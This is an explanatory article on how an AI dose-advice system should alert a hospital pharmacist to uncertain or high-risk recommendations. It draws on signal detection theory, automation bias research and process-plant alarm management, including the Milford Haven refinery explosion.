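# How AI advisory systems should alert human supervisors to uncertain or high-risk advice

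## What an advisory AI must tell its human supervisor

An AI advisory system recommends actions to a human supervisor, who is responsible for the decision. Some of the advice will be wrong, and a supervisor seldom has time to check all of it, so the system needs alerts to point out the recommendations that deserve a second look. Designers must decide which conditions should trigger an alert, how to measure the model's uncertainty, how much uncertainty is too much, and how to keep supervisors responding to alerts.

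Suppose a hospital's AI recommends 1,000 drug doses a day to one pharmacist. For each order, the system uses the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other drugs to propose a dose, which the pharmacist can approve or change. At a minute each, checking them all would take almost seventeen hours. Working faster probably wouldn't solve this. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* describes a study at a large Houston hospital in which the risk of error was highest when a pharmacist verified more than 400 orders in a shift. The data are from 2011 and 2012 and cover only errors that staff reported, so 400 isn't a fixed limit, but 1,000 is far above it.

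An AI system that advises a pharmacist on medication orders can fail in two ways. It may recommend ten times the right dose of morphine without raising an alert, and the pharmacist then approves it along with everything else. Or it may raise alerts on most of 1,000 orders, nearly all of which are sound, until the pharmacist closes every alert without reading it, including the one on the morphine. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) describe both problems in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review that covers fields from journalism to defence: people approve a machine's output without checking it, and people ignore critical warnings because they have had too many others. According to the review, fixing one such problem can make another worse. With alerts, raising fewer lets more wrong doses through, but raising more leads the pharmacist to read fewer of them.

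Escalating a case means handing it to a person for review instead of letting the recommendation stand. A system usually does this when a confidence or risk score crosses a set value, called the threshold. If the hospital sets the threshold at 90% confidence, a dose with a score of 89% goes to the pharmacist for review, and one with 91% joins a batch that the pharmacist signs off all at once but is still responsible for.

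Not every advisory system can give a confidence score. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* separates clinical tools that apply IF-THEN rules from those that use machine learning. A rule either fires or doesn't, so it gives no degree of confidence. A machine-learning model bases its advice on patterns in past records and can attach a confidence score to it. The score helps, but somebody must decide what it means. Process plants such as refineries have used fixed rules for decades to manage equivalent signals, which their engineers call alarms.

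### Uncertain advice and high-risk advice

Uncertainty and risk are separate reasons to raise an alert. A recommendation is uncertain when there is a substantial chance that it is wrong, and high-risk when a wrong dose would do serious harm. A recommendation can be one without being the other, but it is easy to build a system that raises alerts only for uncertainty.

| | Mild consequence if wrong | Severe consequence if wrong |
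|---|---|---|
| **Model confident** | A standard laxative dose for an adult after surgery | A weekly methotrexate dose for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis and healthy kidneys |
| **Model unsure** | A vitamin D dose for a patient with no recent blood level on record | A digoxin dose for a frail patient whose kidney function is falling |

The laxative order can go through. The digoxin order clearly needs human review because digoxin, a heart drug, is toxic at doses close to the ones that help, and failing kidneys clear it slowly. The vitamin D order is uncertain but doesn't justify an interruption, so it can go on a list for review at the end of the day.

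Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. A system that alerts supervisors only when the model's confidence is low will miss a confident mistake like this, however dangerous it is. An alert triggered by the drug or the patient, regardless of the model's confidence, can fill this gap. January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, includes an example in which software flags low potassium or magnesium when a clinician prescribes digoxin. The flag needs only a prescription and a lab result. Most orders that trigger such alerts will be fine, so the hospital has to judge which drugs are dangerous enough to justify the unnecessary alerts.

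### Why the model is unsure

A model's advice can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has learned from too few cases like the current one. If a hospital's model learned only from adult records, for example, any dose it proposes for a premature baby is an extrapolation. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the case itself is ambiguous, however good the model is. Two patients with identical records may need very different doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and no model can determine from those records which patient needs which dose.

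The difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less simple than the usual textbook definition, in which more data removes the first but not the second. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data is collected from the same source, and can be reduced only with data from a different one. Records from a neonatal unit, for example, would help with the baby far more than another million adult records. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, notes that developers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring something new. A test for the genes that affect a patient's response to warfarin, for instance, would help tell the two patients apart.

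So it is more useful to ask what would settle the doubt than whether anything could. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) matches each source of doubt to a response by the people who build the system. They can let the system abstain where the classes of case overlap, and collect more training data where the data are thin. The pharmacist also has to choose a response, but for the patient being treated now. With the baby, the sensible course is to set the model's number aside and work from a neonatal reference. With warfarin, the number may be the best available starting point, and the pharmacist would then order a test or watch the patient's blood results. The pharmacist can't tell which situation applies from an alert that reads only "low confidence".

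### The four outcomes of an alert rule

Whatever sets off the alerts, every recommendation ends up in one of four cells.

| | Advice was wrong | Advice was sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Missed error | Correct silence |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to describe how well an observer tells a signal from noise. The same terms can also describe the supervisor's decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the role of overseer, a hit is when the overseer rejects a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is when it rejects a correct one. In the table above, the terms describe the alert, so an alert can count as a hit even if the pharmacist then approves the dose.

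We can calculate precision and the base rate from the four cells. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem (correct alerts divided by all alerts). The base rate is the share of all recommendations that are wrong (correct alerts plus missed errors, divided by all recommendations).

In a trial reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), an AI compared photographs of filled pill bottles with the prescription and advised pharmacists to accept or reject each one. Of every 100 bottles, 24 held the wrong drug, a base rate of 24%. The AI advised rejecting 22 of those 24, along with 16 of the 76 correct bottles. If advice to reject counts as an alert, 22 of the 38 alerts were correct, a precision of 58%. These alerts concern errors in bottles rather than in recommendations, but the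 arithmetic is the same.

The researchers deliberately filled the test set with errors. They cite a dispensing error rate of about 1.5% of prescriptions in ordinary practice. If the AI checked 10,000 bottles at that rate, with the same success rate on each kind of bottle, it would flag about 138 of the 150 wrong ones and about 2,070 of the 9,850 correct ones. Precision would drop from 58% to roughly 6%, or one real problem in every sixteen alerts. The researchers chose cases that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79%, and nobody would deploy it in that state, but the drop in precision doesn't depend on that choice. A supplier can truthfully advertise that a model flags 92% of errors, but a hospital also needs to know how rare errors are and how often the model flags correct bottles before it can predict how many alerts its pharmacists will get and how many will be false.

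The value of an alert also depends on more than its precision. A hospital may be right to want a second look at every methotrexate order, even though it knows that nearly all of the orders are sound and that almost all of the alerts are therefore false alarms by the definitions above.

Some cells are also easier to count than others. The pharmacist's reviews show which alerts were false. Missed errors leave no such record because nobody reviewed them, so the hospital learns of them only when a patient is harmed or someone later checks a sample of the doses that raised no alert.

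### Why the person in charge may not catch the error

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes pharmacists an unreliable check on errors the system misses. The FDA guidance divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a clinician follows incorrect advice, as when a pharmacist approves the tenfold morphine dose with the patient's weight in plain view. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because no prompt came, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the system showed no warning.

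Errors of omission, in which a supervisor misses a problem the system did not flag, are the harder kind for alert designers to prevent, because good alerts may encourage them. The more reliably a system flags problems, the more reasonable it seems to assume that no alert means no problem. *When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026), an editorial with no data of its own, argues that people checking prescriptions may stop actively judging them and instead infer safety from the absence of an alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and also act on its incorrect advice. The reasons it gives include that users miss the cues to an error and consider the system's judgment better than their own.

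The second reason has some merit. If the hospital's AI is right about nearly every dose, a pharmacist who defers to it will also nearly always be right, and one who argues with it will mostly waste time. But a pharmacist who always defers will miss the few wrong doses that they are there to catch.

Supervisors face other obstacles besides bias. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They point out that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. Without both, oversight makes people responsible for harm they can't prevent. Supervisors need time as much as authority. The FDA does not consider clinicians able to independently review the basis of software's advice on urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have enough time. They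 also need skill, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the person nominally overseeing a system may become less able to check its errors over the years. An alert can direct a supervisor's attention to the dose that needs checking, but it can't supply a missing lab result, the authority to hold the order, or the knowledge to see what is wrong with it.

### Why a confidence figure on every case is not enough

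Even if the system prints the model's confidence beside every dose, someone still has to decide whether 93% is low enough to stop for. If the hospital doesn't set that threshold, the pharmacist will have to make the decision a thousand times a day, and will probably make it differently at the end of a shift than at the start.

The confidence figure also doesn't show how much harm a wrong dose would do. Suppose the figure is well calibrated, so that doses marked 93% are right 93% of the time. The screen would show 93% for both a laxative and methotrexate, although seven wrong doses in a hundred would be a nuisance with the laxative and a disaster with methotrexate.

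Worse, a model can be highly confident about the kinds of input it saw least in training. Lahoti and colleagues describe an image classifier that mislabelled a garment with 0.94 confidence, although its training data contained hardly any similar garments. Calibration may not fix this, because the usual methods rescale confidence scores without changing their order. If a wrong dose scored higher than a sound one before calibration, it still does afterwards, so no threshold would escalate the wrong dose without also escalating the sound one.

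The trial with the pill bottles tested something close to this proposal, since half of the pharmacists saw the model's confidence whenever they had AI help. Each group had 15 pharmacists, who each checked two wrongly filled bottles that the AI had approved. Those who saw the model's confidence still accepted the bottle in 5 of 30 cases, compared with 7 of 30 for those who saw advice without it. The display may have helped, but the difference was only two mistakes.

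The AI's confidence is more useful after the hospital has decided which cases need review. A pharmacist reviewing a dose wants to know how doubtful it is and, above all, why. The FDA guidance recommends that software show clinicians what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. A note that the kidney result never arrived shows the pharmacist what to follow up, which a confidence score of 71% alone does not.

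## How process plants design and manage alarms

In a refinery or chemical plant, a few operators in a control room run equipment they mostly can't see. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and the control system raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. A plant can have thousands of these limits. *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) describes a fictional chemical company with about 4,500 alarms at each of three plants. The number is probably realistic, because Dunn and Sands both help to lead the committee behind the main American alarm standard.

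Old control panels needed a lamp and a wire for every alarm, so engineers had a reason to limit the number. Once an alarm was only a line in a computer's configuration, plants added them freely, and operators got more than they could answer. Plants have therefore spent decades working out what justifies interrupting a person and how often to do it, which a hospital must also decide for its AI.

### What counts as an alarm

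The standards define an alarm as a sound or visual signal that alerts the operator to an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". The phrase "requiring a timely response" excludes the most. A pump starting on schedule is not abnormal, so the message belongs in a log. If the pump's filter will need changing next week, somebody must respond, but not now, so the message belongs on a maintenance list. If a storm is coming and the operator can do nothing about it, an alarm would only distract them.

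ISA, the International Society of Automation, publishes separate guidelines for notifications that aren't alarms. Many of these notifications go to maintenance staff, engineers or managers instead of the control room. ISA calls some of them "alerts", but an AI alert that sends a dose to a pharmacist for review corresponds to a plant's alarm, because both require a response.

Three documents describe how to manage alarms under this definition. ISA-18.2 is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). EEMUA 191 is *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999.

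These are the current editions. ISA still listed its 2016 text in June 2026, although InTech's *Groundbreaking ISA18 Committee Looks to the Future* (2022) announced that work on the next version would begin in 2023. Some official documents still cite older editions. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, refers readers to the 2015 version of IEC 62682 and the third edition of EEMUA 191.

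Dunn and Sands say a plant can build a good programme on the ISA standard, the IEC standard or the EEMUA guide. The two standards set out what a programme must contain, and ISA's technical reports explain how to do it, while the EEMUA guide covers some of both. In 2020 Dunn and Sands considered the two standards almost identical, but the IEC has since revised its version and ISA hasn't, so they may now differ more. Some plants must follow these documents. The US pipeline regulator has required alarm management since 2012, after a series of incidents, and some insurers require it too.

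### The lifecycle, from philosophy to audit

ISA-18.2 divides alarm management into a loop of stages. In the first stage, the plant writes its alarm philosophy, a document that sets rules for what qualifies as an alarm, how to assign priorities, who may change a limit, and how many alarms an operator should receive. In the next stage, identification, engineers use hazard studies, past accidents and existing alarms to list every condition that might need an alarm. ISA-18.2 leaves the methods for this stage to other standards.

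Most of the hard decisions come in the third stage, rationalisation. For each candidate alarm, a team that includes operators works out what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how long that leaves to act. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the candidate isn't an alarm. The team records each remaining alarm's limit, consequence, response and available time in a master alarm database.

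The team also gives each alarm a priority and a class. Operators use the priority to decide which alarm to deal with first. The people who manage the system use the class to group alarms that share a requirement, such as a yearly test.

Rationalisation can change an alarm system drastically. Dunn and Sands' hypothetical company expects to add or remove about half of its alarms, and to change the limit or priority of roughly four in five. It allows two weeks for this at the first plant, and the other two plants then review and adapt the results in three days. With 4,500 alarms and ten working days, the team would have about a minute to establish each alarm's consequence, response and deadline, so it would presumably have to decide many similar alarms together.

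Rushing this work is dangerous because the team can also delete alarms that the plant needs. One of the two authors saw reportable incidents at a company where he worked, after a well-known contractor had "rationalized critical alarms out of existence". A falling alarm count is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved, because the count also falls when a plant removes the wrong alarms.

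In the detailed design stage, engineers decide how each alarm behaves and how it appears on the screen. In the implementation stage, they install and test the alarms and train operators to respond. The alarms then go into operation. During periods of maintenance, technicians take an alarm out of service to test or repair it.

The remaining stages exist because alarm systems deteriorate as sensors drift, the process changes, and people adjust limits without telling anyone. ISA's technical report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of check. Monitoring measures the system's performance, in some respects continuously. Assessment compares those measurements, and less quantifiable evidence such as operators' opinions, with the plant's targets. An audit examines whether staff follow the plant's procedures, including the procedure for making changes.

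That procedure, known as management of change, is a separate stage. Anyone who wants to add, remove or alter an alarm has to propose the change, which goes back through identification and rationalisation before it reaches the control room. Without this step, a night-shift operator could raise a limit to stop an irritating alarm, and the day shift might not learn that the limit had changed until a tank overflowed.

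A new plant normally starts with the alarm philosophy. An existing plant can start with monitoring or an audit, which often shows that a few faulty alarms produce much of the load. Engineers call these alarms "bad actors" and can repair many of them without first rationalising the whole system.

The financial case for all this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The company that Dunn and Sands describe loses $6.4 million to shutdowns, spoiled product and incidents that operators could have prevented. They calculate that better alarms would save about $4.5 million of this, but only by assuming that 70% of the losses would be avoided. The $150,000 to $200,000 they give for outside costs leaves out employees' time, which is likely to be considerable when operators and engineers spend weeks going through alarms.

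### Working back from the consequence

A plant sets an alarm limit by starting from the harm and working backwards. Suppose a tank overflows at 100% and fills at 2% a minute when its outlet is blocked. The operator needs ten minutes to stop it. In ten minutes the level rises by 20 points, so the alarm must sound by the time the tank is 80% full:

alarm limit = overflow level − (fill rate × response time) = 100% − (2% × 10) = 80%

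The ten minutes must cover everything from the alarm until the danger has passed. The operator might take two minutes to notice the alarm and find the right screen, and three more to work out that the outlet is blocked. A colleague then needs four minutes to walk to the inlet valve and one to close it. If the engineers count only the minute spent closing the valve, they will set the limit at 98%, and the tank will overflow before the operator has found the cause.

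A careful engineer adds a margin for gauge error and unusually fast filling. The level gauge may read 2 percentage points too low, and the tank may sometimes fill at 2.5% a minute. At that rate, the level would rise 25 points in ten minutes. Together with the gauge error, this lowers the limit to 73%.

An alarm can be set too early. If the tank often reaches 75% in normal use, an alarm at 73% will often sound when the operator has nothing to do, so it no longer fits the definition of an alarm. The plant then has to change something else. It could run the tank at a lower level, slow the inflow, or put a motor on the valve so that the operator can close it from the control room. The motor would remove the four-minute walk and cut the time the alarm must allow from ten minutes to six, so the limit could go back up to 83%, even with both margins.

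The same calculation shows when no alarm can help. A small tank that fills at 20% a minute goes from empty to overflowing in five minutes, which is half the time the operator needs, so the plant has to protect it with an automatic shutoff.

### Keeping useless alarms off the screen

Even a well-chosen limit can produce useless alarms. If a tank's alarm is set to start at 80% and the level hovers around that limit, ripples in the liquid may set off the alarm dozens of times an hour. Engineers call this chattering. They prevent it with a deadband, which is a gap between the level that starts the alarm and the level that ends it. With a deadband of 3 percentage points, the alarm starts at 80% and doesn't clear until the level falls below 77%, so ripples of a point or two don't set it off again.

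A delay keeps brief spikes, such as a splash on the sensor, from setting off the alarm. With a 15-second delay, the alarm sounds only after the level has stayed above the limit for 15 seconds. But this leaves the operator less time to respond. The tank rises half a percentage point in 15 seconds, so engineers have to lower the limit from 80% to 79.5% to preserve the full ten minutes. That hardly matters in a slow tank, but the same delay might be unacceptable in a reactor where the pressure can double in a minute.

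Operators use priority to decide which alarm to handle first when several arrive together. Plants usually base it on how bad the consequence would be and how soon it would happen. If a tank of cooling water and a tank of petrol would both overflow in ten minutes, the operator should deal with the petrol first. Priority only works if few alarms are ranked high, because it can't help an operator choose among forty high-priority alarms.

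Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a limited time. If a broken gauge sets off a tank's high-level alarm every few minutes, the operator can shelve the alarm until a technician arrives. The time limit ensures that the alarm comes back even if everyone forgets it. Until then the tank has no high-level alarm, so the operator needs another way to watch the level, such as a second gauge.

Suppression by plant state is automatic. When staff empty the tank for cleaning, its low-level alarm serves no purpose, so engineers can program the system to suppress that alarm whenever the tank is out of service. They can also suppress alarms that follow from a known event. If a compressor stops, the flow and pressure downstream will fall, and the operator gains little from a separate alarm for each. ISA treats most suppression of this kind as an advanced method, whereas deadbands and delays belong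 to basic design. One reason for caution is that the system may have the wrong information about the state of the plant. If it lists the tank as out of service when the tank is full of petrol, it will suppress an alarm that the operator needs.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

ISA-18.2 includes approximate targets for the alarms that reach one operator. The main ones are these.

| Measure | Target |
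|---|---|
| Average rate | About 6 an hour, with 12 the most that is manageable |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Fewer than 1% |
| Alarms that stay active for more than a day | Fewer than 5 at any time |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | 1% to 5% at most |
| Priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. Engineers commonly say a flood has begun when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes. Alarms that stay active for a long time, known as standing or stale alarms, fill the list on the screen and make new alarms harder to spot.

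Many plants have been far from these targets. One widely reproduced comparison of industries from the 2000s gives averages of about 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, against a target of 144 a day (six an hour). In the same comparison, about 35% of alarms were high priority, seven times the recommended share.

Plants can greatly reduce the number of alarms. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes one such reduction, though it is a supplier's success story and not a neutral source. The percentage alone doesn't show whether operators can now cope. A 95% cut leaves a plant that had 2,000 alarms a day with 100, which is within the target, but it leaves a plant that had 20,000 with 1,000, about seven times the target.

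The targets rest largely on practitioners' experience of what operators can handle, so twelve alarms an hour is not an experimentally established limit beyond which performance collapses. The targets are consistent with simple arithmetic. If every alarm took as long as the one on the tank, six would fill an hour, and twelve would leave five minutes each. Many alarms need far less time, but operators also have other work, so the right number for a particular control room could be higher or lower.

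Averages can also hide the periods that matter most. One per cent of a year is about 88 hours, so a plant could meet the flood target and still spend that long in alarm floods each year. Those hours are likely to come when something has gone badly wrong and the operator most needs useful alarms.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a summary by the Belgian government's chemical risks directorate, staff shut down every unit except one during the morning. In that unit, an alarm for low liquid level led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, although the control room display showed it as open. Several columns and vessels then overfilled.

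The operators pumped flammable liquid for hours into a vessel that it could not flow out of. The excess reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. According to FABIG's *Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven, UK, 24 July 1994*, a summary by an industry group on fire and blast, about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded. Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000) reported 26 injuries, fires that burned for two days, and property damage in the town two miles away. The operating companies pleaded guilty to four charges and paid almost £200,000 in fines.

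HSE investigated the explosion and reported in 1997 that, in the last eleven minutes before it, the two operators on duty had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, or one every two and a half seconds. At the recommended average of six an hour, one operator would receive that many over nearly two days. Some of the alarms could have shown where the liquid was going, but nobody can read and investigate alarms at that speed.

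HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises the control room graphics for giving no overview of the process. An overview might have helped more than any single alarm, because operators had to compare two flows to see the essential clue, that liquid was entering part of the plant and not leaving it.

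Several failures besides the alarms contributed to the accident. A valve stuck, the display showed the wrong position for it, and the refinery had modified the plant without a proper hazard assessment. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms they would have had a better chance of finding the blockage, but the investigation can't establish that they would have found it. The lessons drawn by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, include documenting the operator's response to each alarm, limiting alarms to a number that one operator can monitor, and assessing the hazards of every modification, even one made in an emergency.

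### What carries over to AI alerts

The requirement that every alarm call for a response applies almost unchanged to AI alerts. A hospital could rationalise its AI's alerts as a plant does and record the results in an alert register, a written list of every alert with its cause, consequence, required response and time limit. A bare "low confidence" alert would not qualify, because it calls for no particular response. An alert on digoxin for a patient with falling kidney function would qualify, because the consequence is poisoning and the response is to check the latest kidney result and either correct the dose or call the doctor who prescribed it.

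Hospital alerts also have a time limit, which the hospital can calculate in the same way as the limit for the tank. Suppose a dose is due at 6 pm. The pharmacist needs 10 minutes to review the case and perhaps 20 to reach the doctor, and the ward needs 30 to prepare a different dose, so the alert must arrive by 5 pm. If a nurse will give an emergency drug within five minutes, an alert to a pharmacist in another building comes too late, as it does for the small tank. The hospital would need a different safeguard, such as a fixed maximum dose on the infusion pump.

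Plants also limit how many alarms an operator should receive, which few suppliers of AI advice seem to consider. At six alerts an hour, a pharmacist would receive 48 in an eight-hour shift, or about 5% of the 1,000 recommendations. The hospital should work out how many alerts its pharmacist can handle before it switches the system on, rather than copy that number. If each review takes three minutes, 48 reviews take less than two and a half hours, and the pharmacist could handle more. If 150 orders a day need review and the pharmacist has time for only 80, the hospital needs another pharmacist. Changing the alert threshold to fit the limit would leave 70 orders a day without a review they need.

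A daily alert budget won't prevent floods of alerts. If the connection to the laboratory fails, kidney results will be missing for every new order, and the AI may raise 200 alerts in an hour for a single fault. Process plants have the same problem when a compressor stops and sets off every alarm downstream. The hospital could use the plants' remedy and replace the 200 alerts with one that shows the laboratory connection is down and which orders it affects. It would still have to hold the riskiest of those orders until the results arrived, because suppressing the alerts doesn't make the doses safer.

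Change control may matter even more for AI than it does in a plant, because a supplier's new version of a model can change the confidence score on every drug overnight, even though nobody has touched the threshold. When a plant engineer moves the limit on one tank, the other 4,499 alarms stay as they were. A hospital that treats a new model version as a routine software update could find that its alerts have doubled or halved. It would notice a doubling, but it might see a halving as an improvement.

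Other parts of plant practice fit AI advisory systems less well. Deadbands and delays depend on an ongoing measurement, whereas a system usually recommends a dose once. Plant operators also find out fairly soon whether their response worked, for example when the level in a tank stops rising. A pharmacist who changes a dose may never find out whether the original would have done harm, and so has much less chance to learn which alerts deserve attention.

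The most important difference is that the tank's 80% limit is based on physical quantities, while a 90% confidence threshold relies on a statistical pattern in past cases. A gauge measures the tank's level, and the limit follows from the tank's size and how fast it fills. If those figures are right, the operator will have ten minutes, regardless of what happened with other tanks. But if the hospital opens a kidney unit and begins to treat patients unlike those in the records, the statistical pattern may no longer hold, even though the confidence score can look the same as before.

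Plant measurements fail as well, as the valve at Milford Haven showed, but a technician can walk out to a valve and see whether it is open. A hospital cannot tell from a single dose whether 90% confidence still means 90%, because even a perfectly calibrated 90% score is wrong one time in ten. It has to review many doses with similar scores and count the errors, which takes time. If it checks 100 such doses and finds 90 correct, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%. At the lower end, the doses it lets through at that score would contain nearly twice as many errors as it expects.

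## Choosing the conditions that should raise an alert

Almost anything an AI computes could be used to trigger an alert, so a large part of building the hospital's alert register is deciding which conditions to leave out.

### Building the alert register

Each row of the register describes one alert. It lists the condition, the rule or model that detects it (the detector), the consequence and how severe it would be, the response, and the time limit.

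As in an industrial plant, a condition that needs no distinct response goes in a log instead of raising an alert. Two conditions with the same response can share a row. For example, the pharmacist needs a new kidney result whether the last one is missing or three weeks old, so a second alert would add nothing.

Four rows for the dose-advice system might look like this, with invented times.

| Condition | Detector | Consequence if ignored | What the pharmacist should do | Time available | Severity |
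|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends daily methotrexate for arthritis | Fixed rule on drug, diagnosis and frequency | Poisoning, possibly death | Hold the order and call the prescriber | 4 hours, until the pharmacy releases the drug | Critical |
| A patient on digoxin has no kidney result from the past 48 hours | Fixed rule on the laboratory record | Digoxin builds up to a toxic level | Get a new result before approving the dose | 3 hours, until the dose is due | High |
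| The patient is unlike those in the training records | Learned detector of unfamiliar input | A dose several times too high or too low | Set the AI's dose aside and work from a specialist reference | 1 hour | High |
| The model has low confidence in a warfarin dose | The model's confidence score | Clotting drifts out of range over several days | Check the latest clotting test, or order one | 6 hours, until the evening dose | Medium |

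The time available must also allow for any delay in detection. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks orders for anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots. It fetches new prescriptions once an hour. That is often enough for an evening dose of warfarin, but a patient could receive a drug due in thirty minutes before the pharmacist gets the alert.

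Low confidence in a vitamin D dose gets no row because nobody needs to act on it today. Pharmacists may still benefit from knowing the model is unsure, and the screen can show the doubt beside the dose without interrupting anyone. An alert would only tell them to be careful, which is not a response that anyone can time or check. Systems that don't test whether an alert calls for a specific response can produce a lot of useless reading. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites a study by Zwietering and colleagues in which a rule-based system made an average of 4.8 remarks per patient, 85% of which required no action.

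### The candidate conditions

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes that AI systems should flag uncertain and high-risk cases for human review. The signs of uncertainty it lists include low confidence, shifts in the data, input outside the system's scope and missing evidence. The proposal comes with no test results, but the list is a reasonable place to start.

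Low confidence is the most obvious condition for an alert and often the hardest to match with a response, because the right response depends on the drug and on why the model is unsure. The register therefore needs a separate row for each response.

Unfamiliar input needs its own detector because a model's confidence scores can be high even for kinds of cases that were rare in its training data. Sometimes a rule is enough. If the hospital knows that the training records contained nobody under 18, an age limit will catch every premature baby. A learned detector is more useful for combinations that nobody thought to exclude, such as a patient of ordinary age and weight who takes three drugs that doctors rarely prescribe together. If the whole patient population changes, as when the hospital opens a kidney unit, the notice should go to the people who maintain the model, because the pharmacist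 can't correct it one dose at a time.

Missing, outdated or contradictory data are easier to detect, and the pharmacist can often fix the problem. If a patient weighed 80 kg last week and the record now shows 8 kg, someone should check the weight before discussing the dose. The alert system can have the same faults. In a pilot of the anticoagulant system, Jeong and colleagues found that it retrieved outdated laboratory results and miscalculated how long treatment had lasted. Of 667 alerts, 84 were technically wrong. The team revised nine rules and added six, and in the next test at that hospital all 88 alerts were technically correct.

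Advice also needs an alert, even when the system is confident in it, if an error would be severe or irreversible. An injection, for example, can't be taken back, while a pharmacist can still correct a tablet due tomorrow. For drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a harmful one, Kang and colleagues would require a second clinician to approve the change. The hospital can reduce needless interruptions by narrowing the condition that triggers an alert. An alert on daily methotrexate for arthritis catches a known lethal mistake with few false alarms, whereas an alert on every methotrexate order would interrupt the pharmacist for many orders that are sound. But the narrow alert would miss a weekly dose that was ten times too high.

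The system should also raise an alert when its advice falls outside its authority or the hospital's written procedure. Suppose the hospital has approved the AI only for general adult wards, and it recommends a chemotherapy dose. Even if the dose is correct, the pharmacist on duty may also lack the authority to approve it, so the alert should go to an oncology pharmacist.

The last candidate is disagreement with a rule or a second model. When the AI's dose breaks a rule, the alert can cite that rule as the reason. When the AI proposes 5 mg and a second model proposes 2 mg, the pharmacist learns only that at least one of them is wrong. That alert becomes useful if the system can trace the difference to a cause, such as the two models using different body weights for the same patient.

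### Fixed rules and learned detectors

People write the limits in a fixed rule, whereas a learned detector uses past records to identify cases that look wrong. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes a common kind, which estimates how likely a dose is for a patient with particular characteristics and flags very unlikely doses. If patients of a certain weight and kidney function almost always receive 2 to 10 mg of morphine, the detector would flag an order for 50 mg even though nobody wrote a limit for those patients.

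Learned detectors can therefore catch problems that no one wrote a rule for. But they compare a dose with the usual one, which may itself be wrong. Jeong and colleagues cite research on a newer class of anticoagulants in which 24% of patients with an irregular heartbeat received them off-label, meaning outside the approved instructions. Doses that are too low increase the risk of stroke without reducing major bleeding. If underdosing is common in the training records, a learned detector may treat it as normal, whereas a rule taken from the approved instructions would flag it.

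A learned detector can also miss the same errors as the people who labelled its training data. The anticoagulant model learned from 75,200 orders, of which 812 (1.1%) counted as errors because a pharmacist had intervened. In later tests, at least two pharmacists reviewed every order and found errors in 2.6% of orders at the same hospital and between 5.3% and 12.9% at two others. The periods and hospitals differ, but part of the gap may come from errors that pharmacists overlooked in routine work, which the model would have learned to treat as correct orders.

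Rules are easier to verify than learned detectors. A tester can read the rule, enter an order on each side of the limit, and see whether the alert appears. To verify a learned detector, the hospital has to count its successes and failures over many cases. If a particular error occurs once in 1,000 orders, the dose-advice system needs about 100 days to produce 100 examples. Commercial secrecy can make verification harder. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes a trial of MedAware, a commercial system that learns from patient records, and notes that the trial report doesn't explain how the machine learning works.

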